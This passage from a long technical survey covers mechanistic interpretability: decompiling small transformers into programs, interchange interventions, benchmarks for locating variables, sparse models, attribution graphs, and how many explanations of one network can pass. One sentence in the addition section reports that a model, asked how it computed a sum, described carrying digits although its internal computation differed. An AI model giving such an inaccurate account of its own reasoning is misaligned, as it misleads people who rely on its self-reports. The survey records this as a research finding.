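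The fourth step replaces the remaining matrices and functions, where possible, with entries from a small library. One entry selects positions where the key equals the query, another selects the position just before the current one, and a third turns the largest number in a list into 1 and the rest into 0. If no library entry fits a matrix, an optimizer pushes the matrix's values towards zero and then towards whole numbers. A function that fits no library entry stays in the program, and the researchers examine which inputs lead to which outputs.

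In the published programs, library entries replaced 34% of the selects, 30% of the projections and 19% of the feed-forward operations, so most operations still needed human interpretation.

### A program for copying

One network learned to copy a string of numbers in which no number appears twice. The input ends with a separator, after which the network has to produce the numbers in order and then an end marker. Every operation in the extracted program could be expressed with the library:

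1. Select the position just before the current one.
2. Store the symbol found there in a1.
3. Select positions where a1 equals the current symbol.
4. Store the symbol found there in a2.
5. Give the symbol in a2 a high score as the next output.
6. Add a small constant score for the end marker, which wins if there is no other candidate.

Suppose the network has to copy 14, 23, 6, 9 and has already produced 14 and 23.

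| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 | 23 |
| a1 | – | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 |

The current symbol is 23, and a1 is 23 only at position 4. That position holds a 6, so the program outputs 6. Special rules in lines 3 and 5 handle the markers, so that when the current symbol is the separator, the program outputs the first number of the string. This is the induction mechanism from the causal scrubbing experiments, found here without anyone proposing it.

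A circuit for the same behaviour would be much less compact. For one fixed input, it could contain a connection from position 4 to position 8. But the right symbol may be anywhere in another string, so a circuit that covers all strings has to connect the output to every position. Longer strings would need additional connections. Line 3 covers all these cases because it refers to a property of the position, not its number. "All lengths" here means lengths up to the longest input the network can accept, about 150 symbols.

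The program also shows why repeated numbers cause trouble. If 23 occurred twice, line 3 would select two positions and line 4 would average the symbols that followed. For strings in which only pairs of neighbouring numbers are unique, the networks match the last two symbols instead. Huang and colleagues decompiled one such network at two points in its training. At the earlier point, it matched each of the two symbols with a separate select and added the scores. Later, the feed-forward block combined three neighbouring symbols into one variable before any matching. The algorithm had changed, but accuracy was almost the same.

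### A program for brackets

Another network was trained on strings of properly nested brackets, at most four deep. At each position, it must predict which symbols can come next: an opening bracket, a closing bracket or the end marker. The program extracted from it has four lines, which average all symbols so far, apply a function to the averages, use the results as scores, and convert each score into a yes or no.

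The averages are shares, not counts, and the same depth can produce different shares in strings of different lengths. The start marker solves this problem because it occurs exactly once. Dividing the other shares by its share gives back the counts. Let A, B and S be the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. The function then behaves as follows:

- An opening bracket is allowed if A − B < 4S.
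- A closing bracket is allowed if A > B.
- The end is allowed if A = B.

| Brackets so far | A, B, S | Depth, (A − B)/S | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | opening, end |
| ( | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1 | opening, closing |
| ( ( ( ( | 4/5, 0, 1/5 | 4 | closing |
| ( ( ( ) ) ) | 4/9, 4/9, 1/9 | 0 | opening, end |

Unlike the parenthesis classifier studied by Redwood Research, the program does not check whether any bracket closed before it opened. The check is unnecessary because the training and test data contain only valid strings.

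People wrote the inequalities after looking at the function's outputs on sample inputs. No library entry fitted the function, so the program that matched the network on 99% of strings uses a fitted neural network at this line instead of the three inequalities. It would be easy to test whether the inequalities score as well. The two versions could differ on long strings. After 150 brackets, one level of depth changes A − B by only 1/151, so a learned function has to place its thresholds very precisely, while the inequalities are exact at any length.

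### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers with one, two or four layers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They wanted to test a conjecture associated with *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), that transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks that a short RASP program can solve. If the networks generalize because they contain such programs, it should be possible to extract the programs.

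| Tasks | Generalized to longer inputs | Decompiled | Did not generalize | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three failures on algorithmic tasks were on parity, binary addition and copying strings with many repeats. The 56-line and 16,201,616-line programs for finding the most frequent letter in a string shrank to the same three lines, which compute each letter's share, use the shares as scores, and convert the scores to probabilities. The sorting program repeatedly selects the smallest number larger than the current one.

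The count of successes includes some easy tasks. Three of the nine formal languages can be handled without attention. One consists of strings of 1s, and its program is a constant because another 1 or the end of the string is always allowed. In the other two, the current symbol determines which symbols may follow, so the program is a lookup table.

The researchers also trained ten networks with different random starting weights on each of the eight algorithmic tasks. For the most frequent letter task, the ten networks had seven different pruned graphs but the same program, because a program does not depend on which head performs the computation. Decompilation was less closely linked to generalization in these networks. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, two networks could be decompiled although none of the ten generalized. On the task with unique pairs, all ten generalized but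 only seven could be decompiled.

### What the match score shows

To succeed, the program must give the same answer as the network at every scored position of an input. This is strict for copying, because a program that agreed with the network on each symbol 99.9% of the time, independently, would match it on a whole string of 100 symbols only about 90% of the time. Finding the most frequent letter has one scored position, so a program could pass while giving a different answer from the network on one input in ten.

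Two of the published programs miss the standard in their final form. Replacing matrices with simpler ones reduced agreement from 92% to 80% for a network that computes interleaved majorities, and from 94% to 86% for one that counts upwards. The pruned versions had passed, but the simplified ones are what people read. (For both tasks, a network with a different architecture gave a program that stayed above 90%.)

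Every line of a pruned program comes from the network's own weights. Agreement on outputs would be weak evidence if someone had written the program independently instead. The pruning experiments replaced everything outside the program with constants, and the behaviour survived. The remaining paths are therefore sufficient, though the constants were chosen to make them so.

Later steps weaken the connection to the original weights. Splitting a feed-forward block involves fitting new functions, and the optimizer that simplifies matrices uses the loss on the original task, which rewards correct answers and not just the network's answers. Library entries can also tidy up a mechanism. In the copying program, they raised the share of strings copied correctly from 93% after pruning to 100%, while agreement with the network rose only from 92% to 94%. (These figures are hard to reconcile, since the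 network itself copies at least 99% of strings correctly at every length tested, and two models that are almost always right must almost always agree.)

Swapping the program's intermediate variables would test more than sufficiency, but Huang and colleagues did not do this. In the copying example, let the source string be 14, 6, 23, 8, so the values of a1 at positions 2 to 5 are start, 14, 6 and 23. If a researcher puts these values into the base run, position 5, which holds a 9, becomes the only position where a1 is 23, and the program predicts 9. Without the swap, the base run gives 6, and in the source 23 is followed by 8, so neither string alone gives 9.

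The exact rewriting specifies what a1 contributes to the residual stream, so to run this test the researcher only has to subtract the base's contribution and add the source's. The swap has to be done in the original network, because the pruned network computes the same thing as the program and would pass almost automatically. If the original network contains a second mechanism that also finds the next symbol, pruning may have removed it without changing the answers, but during a swap in the original network it would still push the output towards 6.

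### What a failure means

Huang and colleagues regard the failures as informative, because a network that breaks down on long inputs probably relies on heuristics and has no short general algorithm for the method to find. But the method may fail simply because the program has to match the network on inputs of up to 150 symbols, including those on which the network's answers are wrong and perhaps erratic.

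The researchers tested this with six networks that were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 symbols but poor on the longest inputs. When they counted only short inputs, three of the six networks could be decompiled, which supports the researchers' view. The other three still could not, even though their answers on those inputs were nearly always right, which supports the alternative.

The five formal-language networks that generalized but could not be decompiled are harder to explain by heuristics. All five scored 100% at every length tested, but agreement fell below 90% for each when fixed constants replaced the division in layer normalization. D-RASP has no operation for that division, so it may be too narrow to describe these networks. The researchers' heuristic explanation has some theoretical support for one of the five languages. C-RASP, a closely related dialect, provably cannot express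 that language, and Huang and colleagues suspect that their random test strings were too easy to expose the network's mistakes.

A short program certainly exists for brackets nested at most three deep, so the failure at that depth can't be explained in the same way. The networks for depths 2, 4 and 12 all yielded programs that count brackets, and changing 4S to 3S in the inequalities above gives a correct program for depth 3. The depth-3 network may compute its answer in some other way, or it may also count brackets, using layer normalization for part of the arithmetic. A dialect that included the division in layer normalization could help distinguish these possibilities.

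## How far do these methods reach in language models?

The transformers that Huang and colleagues decompiled had at most four layers, and each had learned only one task. Language models are harder to explain, partly because nobody knows in advance which program to look for. The same weights handle thousands of tasks, so units that matter for one task usually serve others too. A variable may also appear at one word in one layer and move to another word a few layers later.

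There are also far too many candidates to list. By the counting rule for D-RASP, a transformer with 32 layers of 32 attention heads would become a program with more than 10⁵⁸ variables before pruning. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reports that in models with over 100 billion weights, fine-grained causal tests require so much computation that researchers have to give up some detail. In most studies, researchers therefore pick one behaviour, test a few programs for it, and leave the rest of the model unexplained.

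### Price tagging in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) were among the first to test whole programs by swapping activations in a general-purpose language model. They used Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. It has 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave a price. The researchers kept the gap between the two bounds at 2.50 to 7.50 dollars because Alpaca made too many mistakes outside that range. Within it, Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They compared four programs, all of which solve the task perfectly:

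- **Left boundary** stores whether the price is above the lower bound. The last step checks the upper bound.
- **Left and right boundary** stores the result of each check in its own variable and answers yes if both are True.
- **Midpoint distance** stores the midpoint between the bounds. The last step answers yes if the price is no further from the midpoint than half the gap.
- **Bracket identity** stores both bounds and leaves all the comparing to the last step.

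These programs predict different results for the same swap. Suppose the base prompt has a price of 7.00 and bounds of 2.00 and 6.00, and the source prompt has a price of 1.00 and bounds of 2.50 and 6.50. The correct answer to both prompts is no.

| Variable swapped | Value in base | Value in source | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price is above the lower bound | True | False | No |
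| Price is below the upper bound | False | True | Yes |
| Midpoint | 4.00 | 4.50 | No |
| Both bounds | 2.00 and 6.00 | 2.50 and 6.50 | No |

Distributed alignment search leaves the size of each variable's subspace to the researcher, and Alpaca holds 4,096 numbers at each position in each layer, so there are thousands of sizes to try at every location. Wu and colleagues made the size learnable too. After the rotation, coordinate k gets the weight

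m_k = σ((k − b₁)/β) · σ((b₂ − k)/β),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A swap takes a share m_k of the coordinate from the source and the rest from the base. Coordinates well inside the boundaries b₁ and b₂ have weights near 1, and those well outside have weights near 0. Training adjusts the boundaries along with the rotation while β shrinks, which makes the weights approach exactly 0 or 1. If a location has no useful information, the boundaries close up and nothing is left to swap. In successful runs, each variable ended up with 5–10% of the dimensions, or about 200 to 400.

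The researchers searched seven of the 32 layers, at every position from the price to the end of the prompt. The table compares the best result for each program with the approximate score of a random rotation.

| Program | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | 0.60 |

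The two boundary programs beat the random rotation by about 0.4, and the other two by only about 0.1. (The left boundary program's IIA can exceed Alpaca's accuracy because some swaps correct a mistake.) The two successful programs are compatible because the first is a coarser version of the second. The boundary checks were easiest to find in layer 10, shortly after the price, and at the last token in later layers. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca makes the checks early and copies the results to the position where it produces its answer.

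The alignment also worked on new prompts. When it was learned with bounds of 5.49 and 8.49, it scored 0.95 with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51. It scored 0.83 both when irrelevant text preceded the instruction and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". Alignments that the search found by chance in an untrained network failed all of these checks.

This is good evidence that Alpaca represents the boundary checks, but it doesn't show how Alpaca determines that 7.00 is more than 6.00, which is arguably the hardest part of the task. The programs also never make mistakes, so they can't explain why Alpaca gets 15% of the prompts wrong.

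### Different programs for different inputs

An IIA of 0.70 could mean that the program describes the network perfectly on some inputs and not at all on others, or that it is slightly wrong on every input. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, address this ambiguity by assigning different programs to different inputs.

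They first trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. Each candidate program stores one quantity: a single number, the sum of two numbers, or the total. The program that stores the total matched the network at every layer, but this match is trivial because it shows only that the answer passes through the layer. Up to layer 4, the search could also locate X, Y and Z separately. By layer 11, it could locate only the total. Between those layers, only the total program matched completely. The program that stores X + Y did better than those that store the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it can use X but not Z when it processes Y.

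To combine programs for one layer, the researchers use a greedy procedure:

1. For each program, make the swap between every two inputs in both directions. The pair scores 1 if both results match the program's predictions, 0.5 if one does, and 0 if neither does.
2. Add inputs to the program's set, starting with those that match best, as long as the average score of the pairs in the set stays above a chosen threshold.
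3. Keep the program with the largest set, remove its inputs, and repeat with the remaining inputs.
4. Give any leftover inputs to the trivial program.

The explanation's strength is the share of inputs that aren't assigned to the trivial program. For example, if a program's set contains five of eight inputs and their ten pairs have a total score of 4.5, the program explains 62.5% of the inputs with an IIA of 0.45. A higher threshold makes the explanation more accurate but usually leaves more inputs unexplained.

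The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. A network could work from the inside out, or it could first apply De Morgan's law, which turns this expression into "X or not Y". At layer 10, with a threshold of 100%, no single program explained more than about half of the inputs. One combination of two programs explained 75%, and another explained 88%. At a threshold of 80%, each program alone explained all the inputs, so combining them didn't help. Similarly, combinations helped on the addition task only at thresholds of 90% or more.

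The 88% is probably too high. The procedure chooses the sets using the same swaps that produce the score, and it ignores swaps between inputs in different sets. The search for each variable also had to fit nearly 3 million parameters to find 256 dimensions among the 15 × 768 numbers in a layer, but it trained on only 4,096 swaps. The result is a list of inputs for each program, without a rule for which inputs belong to which program, so it doesn't explain why the network would treat them differently.

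### Comparing methods for locating variables

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) supplies the program and the pairs of inputs, and each method has to find a given variable in the model. The models have up to 8 billion weights. The benchmark leaves out questions that the model answers incorrectly, so its scores apply only to cases where the model succeeds.

One task uses multiple-choice questions such as what colour a brown box is. The program finds the position of the right option and then its letter. The source question has its answer in a different position and uses different letters, so that the two variables can be tested separately. Swapping in the source's position should make the model choose the letter at that position in the base question, whereas swapping in the source's answer should make it give the source's letter. Another task asks for the country, continent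 or language of a city, and a good method can change one of these without affecting the others.

In the third task, addition, the variable is the carry. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. The table gives the IIA in percent for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. The last two rows come from a later contest.

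| Method | Position of right option | Country of a city | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 77 (91) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) |
| Selected single units | 66 (73) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) |
| Selected directions of greatest variation | 53 (74) | 48 (54) | 37 (56) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) |
| All units in the layer | 46 (68) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) |
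| DAS with a simple non-linear function | – | 70 (79) | 53 (65) |
| DAS with a small non-linear network | 81 (94) | 70 (78) | – |

DAS did best of the original methods, as expected, since it is the only one that uses the program to build its directions. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than single units, which is more surprising because researchers train autoencoders specifically to find meaningful features. No method gave convincing evidence of a carry, and in Gemma-2 2B the scores for the carry were no better than chance.

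*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest. One team added non-linear functions to DAS during training, which raised the average score for a city's country by 12 points but did not help with the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that a method this flexible may learn to compute the variable instead of finding it in the model, and they call for more controls.

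*From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a method that, without using the program, divides activation space into regions, each with its own directions. On the city task, the method beat sparse autoencoders and directions of greatest variation by 3 to 16 points, and it beat selected single units in five of six cases. These scores are from validation data, so they may not be directly comparable with those in the table.

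The benchmark also compares methods for finding circuits. It measures how far circuits of various sizes are from reproducing the model's preference for the right answer, so lower scores are better and zero is best. For indirect object identification in Qwen-2.5, a fast estimate based on gradients scored 0.02, ablating every connection individually scored 0.49, and random circuits scored 0.72. Individual ablation is exact but was so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples, which may explain part of its poor result. It also misses interactions between connections, the same weakness that hides backup heads.

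### Models trained to have small circuits

OpenAI researchers trained models that should be easier to explain than ordinary ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many units.

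They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which means the right answer typically had a probability of about 86%. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. Early in the network, one unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. The circuit is close to a readable program with a single two-valued variable.

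The ablation checks described earlier showed that such circuits are sufficient for their tasks and that the model performs badly without them. But the researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, at about a day's work each, and the rest of each model remains unexplained. Even these circuits are not isolated, since the main parts of the string circuit have 41 connections in total and the circuit uses 9 of them.

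A replication posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, also found smaller circuits, but its results cast doubt on whether they capture the model's full computation. Pruning could reach a low loss even on a nonsense task, which suggests that it can build a circuit the model doesn't use. Some pruned circuits lacked attention patterns that were important in the full model or used units in different roles.

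In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), circuits of 20 neurons reproduced the full model's probability for the next word almost exactly on average, across 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. Ablating the circuit left a median of 12% of that probability. It left at most 20% for 11 prompts, but much of the probability remained for some of the others, so other parts of the model could also produce the word in those cases.

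The largest obstacle is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. The OpenAI researchers don't expect the method to produce frontier models. Removing weights after training takes less computation but doesn't have the same benefit, at least for images. According to *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), circuits in pruned vision transformers use at least as large a share of the remaining weights as circuits in the originals.

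The OpenAI researchers therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translator between them at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's unit for quotation mark type from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the sparse model's variables can correspond to something in an ordinary model, but two examples are not enough to show how often they do.

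### Attribution graphs

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied ordinary models by training cross-layer transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the outputs of the feed-forward blocks. They replaced those blocks with the transcoders' features. For a given prompt, they then built an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature contributed to other features and to the answer.

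The graph is a hypothesis that researchers can test by intervening on the original model. In one example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph has an intermediate step for Texas, and replacing the Texas features with those for California changes the answer from Austin to Sacramento. This replacement is essentially an interchange intervention on a variable for the state.

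Anthropic's researchers said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method takes each head's attention pattern as given, so it doesn't explain how the model computes that pattern. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* notes that the weights between features that apply across prompts are noisy, so getting a clean graph requires a separate analysis of each prompt. A graph for the Dallas question therefore doesn't provide a general algorithm for finding state capitals.

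Part of the noise comes from features sharing limited space in the residual stream. According to an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, this sharing can create large weights between features that are never active together. Such weights look like steps in a computation, but they are useless or even harmful to the model.

Testing features one at a time doesn't solve the problem, because features, like backup heads, can stand in for each other. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that ablating a single transcoder feature usually had no effect. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2 2B and 255 in Llama-3.2 1B had any effect when ablated alone.

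### Does a language model add with one algorithm?

Researchers have studied addition intensively because people know good algorithms for it, but they disagree about how language models add. Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general procedure. In this account, many neurons each respond to some pattern in the numbers, and together they make the right answer the most likely one.

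*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) presents evidence that separate groups of neurons handle the ones, tens and hundreds digits of the answer. Intervening on one group selectively changes its digit. The researchers found such groups in a range of models, including ones that read a number like 347 as a single token.

These findings are compatible, since the group for the tens digit could itself be a collection of heuristics. As with the Clock and Pizza networks, the answer depends partly on the level of description. Neither finding shows that models use the school method of carrying digits. The benchmark's low scores for the carry are evidence against that method, although the searches covered only two positions in the prompt and could have missed a carry stored elsewhere.

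Attribution graphs suggest how a model could add without carrying. For 36 + 59, Anthropic's researchers found one path that estimated the size of the sum and another that computed its last digit, 5. Together, the two paths are enough to give 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model instead described the school method of carrying the 1.

Other evidence suggests that a model may represent its inputs well without having a general rule for combining them. Language models often represent a number by its remainders, such as its remainder after division by 10, which is its last digit. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes a Llama-3.2 1B model trained on arithmetic. A simple linear test could recover the last digits of both inputs from the model's activations where it gives its answer, but could hardly recover the last digit of the sum. The model may store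 that digit in a form the test can't detect, but good representations of the inputs don't establish that it has a rule for adding them.

A model may also use both exact rules and heuristics. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses DAS to test an exact program for comparing quantities against heuristic ones. Its title mentions only heuristics, but the paper acknowledges that its methods can't rule out exact computation and that both may exist in the same model. Pîslar and colleagues' approach could help by showing which inputs each program explains.

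### AI agents that propose explanations

Most of these studies depend on a person to think of the right program or to interpret the parts of a circuit. Several projects in 2026 gave this work to AI agents. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent proposes competing explanations of a feature, tests them on prompts designed to tell them apart, and revises them. On Gemma-2 models and weight-sparse transformers, this gave better explanations than asking a model once for a description.

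Other systems work with circuits or individual weights. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces HYVE, in which an agent receives a circuit researchers have already located, forms hypotheses about its parts and tests them with experiments. The agents produced useful explanations, but no single underlying language model was best in every case. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* describes an automated pipeline that could explain a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

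It is hard to judge how good the agents are, because they may remember the published explanations of famous circuits. Fair tests therefore need circuits whose explanations aren't in the training data. Agents can also propose and test many more programs than people can, so a wrong one is more likely to pass by luck. The final check should use swaps the agent has not seen.

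## Can incompatible explanations of the same network all pass?

A wrong explanation can pass without luck if the network has more than one route to its answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example, a network with one input X, which is 0 or 1. Units A and B both copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1.

Suppose a network has two units, A and B, and either alone is enough to produce its answer. If a researcher tests circuits by setting every unit outside them to zero, {A} and {B} both always give the network's answer, and both are minimal. The circuit {A, B} describes the network correctly but is not minimal, so a researcher who selects the smallest faithful circuit would reject it. The researcher would also have no basis for choosing between {A} and {B}, since swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged.

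Setting one unit at a time settles the matter. The table shows the network's output and what each circuit predicts.

| Intervention | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

Setting A to 1 rules out {B}, because {B} leaves out A and so still predicts X. Setting A to 0 rules out {A}, because {A} predicts 0 even though B still carries the input to the output. Both settings are interchange interventions, because 0 and 1 are the values A takes on the two possible inputs.

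Adding interventions can only shrink the set of explanations that pass. But here the researcher knew which units to set. In a large network, two routes may be redundant on some inputs but not others, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish them.

Merging A and B into one variable that copies X also removes the conflict, but the merged program doesn't predict what happens when a researcher sets only one unit.

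### Listing every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. They searched in two directions:

- **Circuit first.** Run every possible subnetwork by itself and keep those that compute XOR perfectly. Then find every way to read the units of each circuit as logic gates such as "and" and "or".
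- **Algorithm first.** Write down a formula for XOR, try every assignment of its intermediate steps to units, and keep the assignments with an IIA of 100%.

The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations. The second search covered only two formulas, and both fitted the network, in a total of 159 placements.

For another XOR network, the circuit-first search found 59 circuits with 114,230 readings. Four of 56 possible formulas fitted, in 12 placements. The published details of this network show that the explanations differ less than these counts suggest. By De Morgan's law, the four formulas form two pairs whose members differ only in which value counts as true, which leaves two programs. One computes "at least one, but not both", and the other does the same and then checks "at least one" again. The explanations still differ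 about location, because the step "at least one" fits either of two units.

The readings of a single circuit overlap in a similar way. In one circuit with 24 readings, a first-layer unit stands for "not both" if the boundary between 0 and 1 is at −0.003, and for "neither" if it is at 0.321. The unit must therefore have at least three levels of activation, lowest when both inputs are 1 and highest when both are 0. Any two-valued reading must merge two of these levels, but a three-valued variable would cover both readings.

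The 24 readings use only six different sets of boundaries. Within each set, they differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of values that no input produces. Suppose one unit stands for "not both" and another for "neither". No input makes "neither" true and "not both" false, so we can't tell from ordinary runs whether the next unit is true when either of these is true or just copies "not both". Running the network on (1, 1) with the "neither" unit's activation swapped in from (0, 0) creates the missing combination, so it can distinguish the two readings.

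This helps explain why the algorithm-first search, which uses swaps, leaves far fewer candidates. In one set of XOR-sized networks, the circuit-first search found an average of 107,000 readings per network, while the algorithm-first search found 2.7 formulas and 9.9 placements. The comparison is not quite fair because the algorithm-first search considers only short formulas.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one reading.

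Training had smaller and less consistent effects:

- Teaching a network several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.
- Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of formulas that fitted, but not the number of placements per formula.
- Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000. It had no clear effect on the algorithm-first search.
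- Showing some inputs more often than others increased the number of circuits.

To test more than logic gates, the researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits. But these layers are as small as those of the XOR network, so the result provides little evidence about wide layers.

### Would two analysts find the same circuit?

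Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can check whether different reasonable analyses find the same one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) does this for GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. The study was motivated by the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of those systems. Such a document is worth little if a second competent analyst would have written an incompatible one.

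Mahale varied seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation, and ran 15,840 combinations. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers and how many components it has. Only 7,561 combinations produced a statement, because in the others no circuit met the preset rule for choosing a circuit's size.

Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. About 48% of the circuits were mainly in early layers and 44% mainly in late ones. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The table shows how often statements still differed when both analysts agreed on one of the seven choices.

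| Choice made the same | Statements that differ |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Measure of how well a circuit performs | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Objective used to search for circuits | 70.2% |
| Threshold for a circuit's size | 70.7% |
| Source of replacement activations | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |

No single standard would solve the problem. Much of the disagreement is about size, though, since the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The searches therefore do better than chance, but not reliably.

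Circuits that look different can still do the same thing, as Makou and colleagues found when they varied the input text. Mahale therefore checked whether pairs of circuits were right on the same prompts. The pairs agreed on 60% of prompts, hardly more than expected for two circuits with the same accuracies and unrelated errors.

Many of the circuits are poor explanations by any standard, which weakens this evidence of incompatible explanations. A third of the circuits have only 10 connections, and circuits of that size are right about half the time. All circuits with 5,000 or more connections gave the same statement, but so did random circuits of that size. The study shows that published methods and settings don't lead analysts to one answer, but not that GPT-2 small contains thousands of accurate, incompatible circuits. It also covers only one model and one task.

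Mahale proposes that a provider should declare the range of defensible analyses and report how many of them support its statement. The most common statement in the study had 41% agreement, below the 80% that even the most lenient standard would require.

### Choosing between explanations that pass

Some philosophers of science take the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to support prediction and control, so they would not regard several passing explanations as a defect. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which posit different entities but make the same predictions.

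In the example with two copies of X, {A} or {B} alone is enough to predict the network's behavior but not to control it, because ablating one unit leaves the other working. An explanation used for control must therefore be right about interventions, so the tests that reject {A} and {B} apply again.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers may choose their purpose, but once they have fixed which interventions count, which kinds of explanation are allowed and how to measure error, it is a matter of fact whether one explanation is best or several tie. If several tie, researchers should report them all. The same applies to a realist, who believes that the network runs one particular algorithm, because the evidence still has to distinguish that algorithm from the alternatives.

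Another proposal is to judge explanations by several criteria at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw their criteria from the philosophy of science. They include accuracy, simplicity, success on new data and being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it raises

log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data if E is true and k(E) is a measure of E's complexity. If the data contain only ordinary outputs, {A} and {B} both satisfy this. Deleting the one unit ruins the accuracy, and adding the other makes the circuit more complex for no gain. If the data include the results of setting A and B, both circuits make predictions that turn out false, and {A, B} wins. The extra criteria help to rank explanations, but in this case only the new interventions reveal the right one.

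Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard compact proofs as a promising way to combine several criteria. The method turns an explanation into a proof of a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A good explanation shows which parts of the computation the proof can skip, so the proof can be short and still give a high bound.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied this approach to a real dispute about networks that had learned to combine the elements of a group, such as the possible reorderings of a list. One team had concluded that the networks represent each element as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Another team studied the same model and concluded that it sorts elements into cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of the group. The 2024 paper offered a third explanation, which gave shorter proofs that guaranteed higher accuracy than the earlier ones.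 This is a good reason to prefer it, but an explanation could give good proofs of accuracy and still misdescribe steps that matter when researchers intervene on the network.

### Clock and Pizza as one algorithm

Two explanations that conflict in detail may also be compatible at a coarser level of description. The first section described the Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition as two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract procedure, although later evidence complicates this account.

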